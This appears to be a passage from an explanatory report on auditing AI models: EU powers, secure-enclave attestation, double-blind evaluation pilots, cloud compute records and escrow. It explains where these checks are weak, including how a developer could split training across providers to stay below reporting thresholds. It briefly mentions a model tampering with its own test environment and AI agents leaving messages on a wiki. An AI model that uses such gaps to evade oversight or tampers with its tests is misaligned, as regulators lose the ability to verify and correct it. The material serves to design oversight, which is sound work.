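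The bill's daily penalty gives a company a reason to comply quickly, which a single fine may not. The largest developers could afford the penalty for some time, so the ban on deployment is probably the stronger incentive. The department runs national laboratories with supercomputers and experience of handling nuclear secrets, so it could test a model on its own machines without the developer seeing the questions. However, gathering the weights of every leading model in one programme would make it a very attractive target for spies. The bill is still a proposal, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

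### What still depends on the vendor

Even the broad powers in the EU regulation leave the vendor some influence over each of the five decisions that shape an audit.

| Decision | Who makes it in an EU evaluation of a general-purpose model | What still depends on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the auditor gets access, and on what terms | The Commission, subject to the courts | The vendor's staff set up the access |
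| Which model the auditor sees | The Commission | The vendor supplies the model, so the Commission needs separate proof that it is the one in use |
| Whether the vendor sees the test questions | The Commission, which can have logging switched off | The tests may run on the vendor's machines |
| What the auditor may publish | The Commission, which can reject a claim of secrecy | The vendor identifies its business secrets, and genuine ones usually stay confidential |
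| Who pays | The Commission, for experts it hires | The vendor may provide the computing power |

Legal compulsion most affects a provider's decision whether to grant access, since refusing risks a fine. The European Commission also has the final say on redactions, which METR did not have at OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company wrongly marks a finding as secret, the Commission can give it a week to object and then issue a decision to disclose the finding.

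It is harder to control how the access is set up. The right to employee-level access helps only if officials know what employees can do. Officials given an account on an internal system, for example, may not know that employees have a better tool for searching transcripts. They could ask the company for a list of its internal tools and who may use them, then ask an engineer to carry out a task while they watch. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not mention interviews or searches of premises, so the Commission may need the company's cooperation even for this.

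Most leading developers are also based outside the EU. They must appoint a representative in the EU, but their weights, servers and engineers may all be in the United States, where the Commission can't force entry. Its power over them comes mainly from their wish to sell in Europe. OpenAI has far more to lose in Europe than 4chan has in Britain, so it is much more likely to cooperate. But if a company kept a new model out of Europe, and only used it internally or sold it elsewhere, the Commission would have little power over that model.

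Foreign governments may also defend their companies. Less than three weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act. The Commission keeps its powers under such pressure, but using them becomes politically riskier.

A regulator that receives a model's weights also needs people who can examine them. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure included people who work on research funding and industrial policy. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation from the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In May, he also noted that the draft amendments to the Act would add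 to the AI Office's work by making it responsible for systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

Other regulators have hired faster. Ofcom had about 350 people working on online safety in 2023, some of them from Meta, Google and Microsoft. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, but it has no legal power to demand a model and instead tests by agreement with developers.

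Outside experts can fill part of the gap, but many of the people with the most experience testing these models have recently worked with the companies that make them. METR has had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic within the past year, and the Commission would have to consider these before appointing METR staff. If the Commission applies the independence test strictly, it may have few experts to choose from, but if it applies the test loosely, a company could question the findings, or the public could reasonably doubt a favourable one.

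## Testing inside secure hardware

The European Commission can order a provider to stop logging the Commission's tests, but it cannot reliably check whether the provider has obeyed. Secure hardware could make the order unnecessary. The vendor loads its model into a sealed part of a computer, the regulator loads its test questions into the same place, and neither can read what the other has put there. Most other arrangements mainly protect the vendor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly weak at keeping the evaluator's secrets.

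### How a chip vouches for its software

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and its administrators. Early enclaves held a single program, but newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can hold a complete virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so an engineer at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

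Encryption alone does not tell the regulator what software is running inside. Remote attestation does, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works. For the benefits regulator, the process would look like this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
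2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
4. The regulator sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the enclave's new public key and the random number.
5. The regulator checks the signature, compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and confirms that the random number is its own.
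6. If everything matches, the regulator encrypts its old claims with the enclave's public key and sends them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the same three checks as step 5. The signature stops the vendor from passing off an ordinary computer as an enclave, the hashes reveal altered software, and the random number stops the vendor from replaying an old report. Including the public key in the report stops the vendor from showing a certificate from a genuine enclave while receiving the claims on another machine.

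The chip usually combines the hashes into one running value. At each layer, the new value is H(old value ‖ hash of the next layer), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two. An altered program cannot erase its own entry, because the layer below recorded it before the program started.

The regulator also has to know which hash to expect. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file with the same hash. Otherwise the regulator knows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed source, so the regulator has to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot use them to target a particular customer.

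The weights usually arrive after the enclave has started, so the startup hashes don't cover them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The regulator can rely on that hash because it has already checked the server's code.

Someone still has to be trusted. The guarantee fails if the chip's secrets leak, or if the cloud company and the chip maker collude.

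### What attestation leaves open

A valid report proves that particular code ran on particular weights in a genuine enclave, but not that the code was secure or accurate. If the approved software allows remote logins, an administrator can log in and change the program after the chip has signed the report. If the regulator's grading program misses half of all wrongful referrals, the enclave will still sign the incorrect figure.

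The attestation report describes what the machine loaded, which may differ from what it is doing an hour later. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. That would require software that keeps measuring the system while it runs, since a report made at startup cannot record later changes.

A test in an enclave also doesn't show that the public gets the same model. The benefits agency could use the hash from the test to detect a substitution only if it also had a trustworthy hash of the model it was using. Customers of the big cloud services generally don't have one. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google sells enclaves to its cloud customers, but people who use Gemini through its Vertex AI service cannot get an attestation for the answers. Users of Amazon's Bedrock can't get one either.

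This may change. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, a service in which the customer can check the enclave's certificate before sending a prompt. Public logs can store the certificates for auditors to review later. With such a service, the benefits agency could compare the hash of the model it uses with the hash from the audit. If the measured software included the system prompt and filters, the vendor's change in June would also have altered a hash. The agency's computers would have to reject answers from any version the regulator had not approved.

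An enclave also can't protect data before it arrives or after it leaves. Miller recounts that a researcher sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone using them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only enclave-based services.

### A protocol that covers both the audit and later use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links a test result to the answers users later receive. The design assumes that the auditor and the model's provider don't trust each other, and that neither trusts the company that owns the machines. It also assumes that an attacker can intercept or alter messages, copy the memory, or return the machine to an earlier state. It does not try to stop attacks that only shut the service down, and everyone has to trust the maker of the secure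 hardware.

The protocol has an optional preparation stage for models too large for the enclave. An enclave makes a quantised copy of the model and signs a statement that links the copy's hash to the original's.

The auditor first agrees on the test with the regulator. The auditor then sends the encrypted test to a new enclave, and the provider sends it the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the software. The enclave releases only an overall result, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test, and the result goes into a public log.

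When people use the model, another enclave loads it and stops if its hash differs from the audited model's. Each user gets an answer with a signed statement that ties the answer to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A claimant whom the system wrongly flagged could use this statement to show the regulator that the audited model made the mistake, and so the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor. They ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The tests covered general knowledge, summaries of news articles and responses to toxic messages.

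| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, four processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

By the paper's prices, running the prototype in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the ordinary machine, without the enclave, with the graphics processor. Most of the enclave's extra cost came from its lack of a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with one to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

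Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could have the quantised copy from the preparation stage audited and serve the full model to the public, using the copy's result as an approximation of the full model's. But the full-precision model scored 7.5 points higher on the knowledge test, partly because of quantisation. The signed statement proves only that the copy was made from the full model, so it can't show that the two behave alike. A regulator should insist on testing the version that claimants face.

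Using Amazon's hardware also weakens the usual assumption that the hardware maker and the cloud operator won't collude, because Amazon is both. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker's signature to trust. But each extra enclave is another place where the weights or questions could leak.

### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

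*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot in which OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried out an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used only public material. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for one of Anthropic's own, and five rows from a set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential test.

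The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor with enclave features. Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. The researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data, and both organisations approved the code. Only the researcher received the result.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The computers took 71 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result. People spent the rest of the time writing the test and agreeing on it.

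The researcher could see the model's full architecture, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model. Both kinds of access would have been serious obstacles if the model had been commercial and the test confidential.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a test with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, the audit institute that Brundage founded, tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own prompts. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the exchange.

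The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

Google's stated aim was to prevent contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. This can happen by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of contamination in about half of 31 models.

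The enclave was a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the enclave and pays for it, but its only special power is to switch the enclave off. Both parties check the attestation and upload their material. Each then reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. They also agree in advance who will receive the result.

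Unlike the 2024 pilot, the procedure lets each party black out the sensitive parts of its code. Hidden code could copy the other side's secrets and send them out, so a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an agreed list. This works because even a very secret program consists of simple operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that are public knowledge and cannot use a network. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the code will not leak the prompts, without learning what it computes.

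AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or answers in either test, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Trask and colleagues report no score for either test, so the public learned how such a test works but not how safely Gemini responded.

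Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measured during the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden than computing. The researchers hope that a simple indicator, like the padlock in a web browser, will eventually replace much of this work.

The pilot is weak evidence that Google would put its strongest model through the same process, because the model used was not one of Google's most valuable secrets. It belongs to Google's range of small, cheap models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025, so the model was more than a year old when Google announced the pilot. Google has since released *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (Google DeepMind).

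### How much still depended on Google

In the August announcement, Isaac and colleagues wrote without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report discloses more about how far AVERI had to take this on trust.

Some of the Gemini software did not use public operations, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. The model server communicated through a channel between programs on the same machine, so it did not need a network connection, but AVERI could not confirm from the code that it never opened one.

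AVERI also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build requires private signing keys. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but could not independently establish that this version was built from the public source code.

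Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users because the cloud company would need the chip maker's help to cheat. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so it had a possible motive to look at the prompts, and it also ran the check meant to detect such cheating. Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware still produced the underlying evidence, but AVERI relied on Google to interpret it.

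Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and risking a scandal over some test prompts for an old model would have been foolish. But a regulator investigating a suspected cover-up needs an arrangement that works even when the vendor has a strong reason to cheat. The partners' ties to Google also matter. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined counts Google among its early funders, and AVERI accepts Google's API credits.

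Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken the protections of several kinds of enclave, so a vendor that owns the building has opportunities to attack the enclave that a remote hacker lacks. The regulator could send inspectors to watch the machine during the test, but it would be simpler to put the machine outside the vendor's building.

### Moving the enclave to another company

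The 2024 pilot had already used a host that was neither the developer nor the evaluator. If Microsoft had hosted the Gemini test as well, Google would have needed help from Microsoft staff to tamper with the machine. Google would also not have been verifying its own attestation if the evaluators had checked the chip makers' signatures themselves or used another company's service.

A new host would not have fixed the other problems. The uninspected Gemini code would be just as hard to check on Microsoft's machines, and if it did send prompts out, it could still do so from there. Google would still have chosen which weights to load. The evaluators would have needed separate evidence that the public was using the same weights, such as an attested public service or the zero-knowledge proofs discussed earlier. Enclaves need much less computation than those proofs, but they require trusting a chip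 maker.

The move would also create a risk for Google, whose weights would sit in a rival's building. If the evaluator hosted the enclave instead, the vendor would risk the evaluator breaking into it. The obvious compromise is a host with no stake in either side, but the largest cloud companies are not neutral about every developer. Microsoft owns a share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. The host could also switch the enclave off, so the regulator would want a contract that penalized this.

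Smaller companies can host such tests too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test that the policy organisation Pour Demain ran on secure enclaves from Tinfoil, which sells the enclaves and published the account. The test ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors. It went deeper than the Gemini pilot because it copied out the numbers that the model computed internally. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need this kind of access to find risks that a model's answers do not reveal.

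The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% during the internal inspection. Each token requires hundreds of small instructions from the main processor to the graphics processor. To save time, the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single command. The inspection tool can't read the model's internal numbers during a replay, so it turns the recording off, and each instruction must then cross an encrypted link between the two processors.

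On another model, a run with both the enclave and the inspection tool took 2.17 seconds, almost five times as long as the 0.45 seconds for an ordinary run. Most of the extra time came from turning off the recording, which would slow an inspection on any machine. The delay matters for a service with millions of users but is acceptable for an audit of a few thousand claims.

Deep inspection also creates a risk of theft, because an evaluator who exports enough of a model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct part of it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful measurements but not the raw weights, with a checkpoint that limits how much data can leave the enclave. The vendor should not set this limit alone, because whoever sets it can also restrict what the audit finds.

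GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test didn't show that a developer would trust the arrangement with a secret model of that size. Trask and colleagues write that the largest models will need enclaves that span many machines. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged that attestation on AI chips still needed research and development before governments could rely on it for oversight. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

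### The vendor's veto over the test

Both sides have to approve the code before the enclave runs it, so the vendor can block any test it dislikes. The benefits vendor might agree to a program that measures the overall rate of wrongful referrals but reject one that compares claimants by nationality. It could also insist that only an average score leave the enclave, which would hide a high error rate among a small group.

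If a vendor refuses to approve a program for a voluntary test, the evaluator can only publish the refusal or abandon the test. A regulator with legal powers could limit the vendor's reasons for refusing. The vendor could object that the program would leak its weights or trade secrets, and an independent expert could check that claim by reading the code. If the expert found that the program would not leak them, the vendor would have to approve it, whatever it was designed to find.

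## What cloud providers can confirm about a model

The company that hosts a model has records that the vendor did not write and usually cannot alter. In the benefits case, the cloud company knows how many processors the vendor rented in June and for how long, and the regulator could ask it for those records directly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers a formal role in AI regulation, much as banks must identify their customers and look out for suspicious transactions.

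The proposal gives cloud providers four roles. As a securer, the provider protects weights and data on its machines from theft. As a record-keeper, it stores information about who used which machines. As a verifier, it compares customers' statements with those records, for example to check whether a developer that reported several small training runs actually carried out a single large one. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers that break the rules.

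To enforce rules, a cloud provider can easily close a customer's account, but according to Heim and colleagues it can't yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If the cloud company closed the benefits vendor's account, every other agency that used the vendor's products would lose them too.

### What a provider can see

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal |
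|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who rented the machines, unless the customer lied |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work resembles training or answering users |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the computing done |
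| Code, weights, training data, prompts | Not normally | Which model ran, and for what purpose |

Heim and colleagues consider the billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. A customer can disguise its power use and network traffic, but doing so will probably slow the work. For the last row, the provider needs the customer's cooperation, a legal order or special hardware.

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data with one another, with little traffic to the internet. Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, it identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. Real data centres are more varied than the research data, and even with a 5% error rate, a provider that checked 2,000 large jobs, of which ten were training runs it had to report, would raise about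 100 false alarms. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing, and that providers investigate when the pattern doesn't match the declaration.

In the benefits case, the records might show that the vendor ran something like a training job in May, which would suggest that it had retrained the fraud model. They would not show the new line in the system prompt that actually caused the extra referrals.

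Provider records can also help investigators after an incident. Researchers found AI agents' messages on an abandoned German wiki. Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, but outsiders could not tell which customer was responsible. Microsoft could probably have identified the customer from its records.

### Estimating the size of a training run

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A provider can estimate the number for a rented cluster:

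operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilisation is 40%:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

This is about three times the EU threshold. The provider knows the number and type of chips and the hours from its own bills, but it has to measure or guess the utilisation. The exact figure hardly matters here, because the total falls below 10²⁵ only if utilisation is under 13%, and few developers would pay for 10,000 chips and use them so inefficiently. Even at 100% utilisation, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁵, so the provider can rule out a run on that cluster above the 10²⁶ operations in the Illinois law from its bills alone.

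Utilisation matters much more for a shorter rental. If the developer rented the same chips for 30 days, the total would be just over 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation and about 7.8 × 10²⁴ at 30%. The number format also matters because many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The estimate is also an upper limit for any one model, because the developer might have used the 90 days to train five models with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations each, all below the threshold.

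A developer could avoid attention by splitting the work. If it used 2,500 chips at each of four providers, each provider would calculate about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations and have nothing to report. It could also use all 10,000 chips at one provider for 22.5 days, then move the half-trained model to the next. Heim and colleagues suggest catching the second method by recording the rate of computing as well as the total. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, so a provider could report a cluster of that size even if the customer left before then.

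Simultaneous splitting is harder to detect. The four sites have to exchange data, which a provider may notice, but *Beyond Training* warns that newer training methods need so little communication that each site's work can look like ordinary computing. Someone would have to add up the figures from all four providers, which would be possible only if the providers reported in the same format and the four customers were known to be the same company.

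A count of operations is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. Developers can improve a model's results by using more computing on each answer, and none of the training thresholds count that computing.

### US rules on identifying customers

The United States began to build a reporting system of this kind in 2023. Executive Order 14110 required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, ten times the peak speed of the cluster in the example. The order also called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on customer identification in January 2024,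 and President Trump revoked the order a year later.

The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers, so it would not have helped a regulator find out what an American developer was doing. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers, but only those using enough computing to train the most capable models. Because such customers are few, a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, including who ultimately owns it, as banks do with high-risk clients.

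### Public logs of the software on a server

Billing records cannot identify a model, but a server with secure hardware can. To let outsiders follow which version is in use, the operator could combine attestation with a public log:

1. The server's hardware signs hashes of the software and weights it has loaded.
2. Before using a new version, the operator adds its hashes to a signed log.
3. Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so the operator can't delete or change an old entry without altering all the later ones. Outsiders keep copies and compare them.
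4. The customer's software checks the server's signed hashes against the log, and refuses to send any data if they are missing.

The log makes it risky to serve one customer a special version, because the operator would have to publish that version's hashes. It also dates each entry. If the log covered the benefits vendor's system prompt, the regulator would find a new entry in June and could ask what had changed. A hash cannot reveal the new wording, so the regulator would still need the text from the vendor or the agency.

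Apple already runs a system like this, Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. ConductAtlas' *Verifiable Transparency and Public Software Inspection* records Apple's commitment to publish the software that runs on these servers, a signed inventory of its components and a log of every version deployed. Apple's devices do not trust server software that Apple has not approved.

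At first the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would also use Google's servers, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports. InfoQ (2026) notes that some of Apple's most privacy-sensitive work will now run on machines that Apple neither owns nor operates. Apple therefore needs to check Google, much as a regulator would.

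Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions against a dishonest host or supplier. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak users' data if someone tampered with them, the attestation relies on at least two independent hardware makers, so one company can't vouch for a machine by itself. This is stronger than the double-blind test of Gemini, in which Google vouched for its own machine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so outsiders can inspect it.

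Apple announced the expansion before the full protections were in place. It said they would arrive gradually during a summer preview, and promised to publish all the compiled software and let security researchers work with live servers. Details of the research programme were due later in the year.

Apple designed the system to protect privacy, so the log helps outsiders establish what software handles their requests, but not whether the model answers them well. Apple alone decides which versions to approve. A regulator that wanted a similar arrangement for the benefits model could require the vendor to log the weights and system prompt and to get the regulator's signature for each new version.

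### Oracle's oversight of TikTok's code

Oracle hosts TikTok's US data and has also had the job of inspecting the app's code. US officials feared that China's government could use TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to manipulate what Americans saw. In response, TikTok and Oracle spent several years and billions of dollars on a programme called Project Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

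In 2024 TikTok told Maryland legislators that Oracle would inspect all the source code entering a secure environment, and that unreviewed code would not run there. Oracle would also compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. If ByteDance compiled the app itself, it could show Oracle one version of the code and send users another. TikTok (2025) said that Oracle and independent inspectors had access to its full source code, including the recommendation algorithm.

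In January 2026 a joint venture called TikTok USDS took over the US business, with a licence to use ByteDance's algorithm. According to the announcement, published by the investor Silver Lake, the venture itself will review source code, "assisted by" Oracle. The venture will also retrain the algorithm on US users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

Oracle's exact duties are unclear. In a letter of 29 May, US Senator Markey (2026) asked the company whether its employees would review any code and whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance licensed. He wrote that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing.

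In a July legal opinion, the Department of Justice (2026) concluded that the venture works independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm. On 10 August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) relied on that opinion to allow TikTok on government devices again. But a legal opinion is a poor substitute for a published review of the code, which would let other experts judge how thorough the inspection was.

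Even a thorough review has limits. Markey raises the possibility of malicious code hidden in an urgent security patch, and notes in his companion letter to the venture that longer reviews delay updates. That delay is acceptable for a new feature but dangerous for a security fix. A recommendation system's behaviour can also change while its source code stays the same, because the system learns from data.

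Oracle also owns 15% of the joint venture, so a damaging finding would reduce the value of its investment. This makes Oracle a weaker overseer than a host with no stake in TikTok.

### What the big clouds offer their customers

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen rest on technology already on sale, such as counting the tokens in each request, recording which region served it and suspending a customer. A method can get this rating if the basic product exists, even if it does not produce evidence a regulator could rely on. For example, cloud companies sell tools for testing models, but the tools do not sign the results. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' reasoning, which lets each company recognise its own text, but outsiders cannot use the signatures to verify where the text came from.

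The biggest gap is still the lack of attestation in Google's and Amazon's main AI services. *Beyond Training* attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that cloud companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. Apple's system supports this view, since it uses Google's servers with attestation at large scale.

Customers get some useful records, but these have limits. The region named in a log is where the cloud company routed the request, which doesn't prove where the chip was. Logs also expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so a regulator that asked in September about the benefits model's answers in June might find the logs already deleted.

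*Beyond Training* rates seventeen of the twenty methods as inadequate against a state-level deployer, its term for a government or similarly resourced actor that operates the servers. It rates the other three as partly effective: attestation, signed records of an agent's actions, and limits on how much a customer can use. Most of the seventeen fail because such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, where no cloud company is monitoring it.

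These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the methods, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

### Conflicts of interest, privacy and private data centres

The largest cloud companies sell their own models or have invested in developers that rent their machines. A provider might hesitate to report a large customer it partly owns, or be too eager to report a rival. Penalties for failing to report would help counter the hesitation. To guard against overeager reporting, the provider could send its raw figures to the regulator, which would decide whether the customer had broken a rule.

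The conflict is worst when a developer has its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply there, so that a company can't escape them by calling its computing internal. But the records would come from the company under investigation. A regulator could compare them with the chip maker's sales and the site's electricity use, which would roughly check the total amount of computing but not what it was used for.

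Privacy is a reason to limit what providers collect. The number of chips a company rents reveals little about any individual, but the prompts sent to the benefits model are full of personal details. *Beyond Training* compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications. The benefits regulator can avoid most of this problem by asking the cloud company only for totals and getting the claims from the agency, which already holds them lawfully.

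Cloud records also can't cover a model that someone runs on their own computer. This is a serious gap in oversight of misuse, because anyone can download a model with public weights. But running a model locally can make a public service easier to oversee. If the benefits agency ran the fraud model on its own server, it could let the regulator inspect the whole machine without asking a vendor or a cloud company.

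### Checking an international agreement

If countries agreed to limit AI training, each would worry that other governments were helping their developers cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries such as the United States and China might check on each other. Ordinary cloud records would not be enough, because a government could order a provider to falsify them.

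Inspectors would first count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The operator would keep a register of what the chips did, and inspectors would re-run a sample of that work in a data centre both countries trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours at full speed. To rule out such a run on these chips alone, the operator would have to account for at least 87% of the chip-hours. If the country had ten such clusters, the unexplained chip-hours across all ten would still have to stay below 2.8 million, so the operators would have to account for almost 99% of the total.

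Limits on network speed could reduce the need to inspect what the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still send answers to users, because text takes up little space, but training a model across several groups would be inefficient because they would have to exchange much more data. Inspectors would have to watch the cables but would not need to see any code.

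Physical inspections could begin as soon as governments agreed to them. Most of the other methods still needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. Re-running the work also requires a data centre that neither side thinks the other has compromised. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new hardware and could reveal a data centre that a government had not declared.

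## Weights and code held in escrow

Re-running a disputed decision requires a working copy of the system outside the vendor's control. Escrow can provide one if the vendor deposits the system with a third party, which releases it only under conditions agreed in advance. Cloud records can show how much computing a vendor used, but they aren't enough to re-run a decision.

### How ordinary software escrow works

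Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves against the collapse of a software supplier. The usual arrangement has four steps:

1. The vendor gives an escrow agent its source code and the instructions for building the product, and adds new versions as it releases them.
2. The agent verifies the deposit. The cheapest check establishes only that the files open and match a list. A thorough one builds the product from the deposited code and compares it with the customer's copy.
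3. The contract sets the release conditions, which are usually the vendor's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the product.
4. When the customer reports that a condition has occurred, the vendor has a short time to object. The agent then releases the code or waits for an arbitrator's decision. The customer may normally use the code only to keep its own system running.

A customer that skips the thorough check may find out only at release that a vital file is missing.

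An escrow clause can also be mistaken for a right to audit. SAS stayed in business throughout the dispute over Houston's teacher scores, so a standard escrow agreement would probably never have released the code the teachers wanted to examine.

### Continuity, evidence and inspection

| Purpose | Who receives the deposit | When | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The customer | The vendor fails or stops supporting the system | The latest working version |
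| Evidence | An investigator or court | After an incident | The exact version in use at the time |
| Inspection | The regulator | Whenever it chooses | The current version, ready to run |

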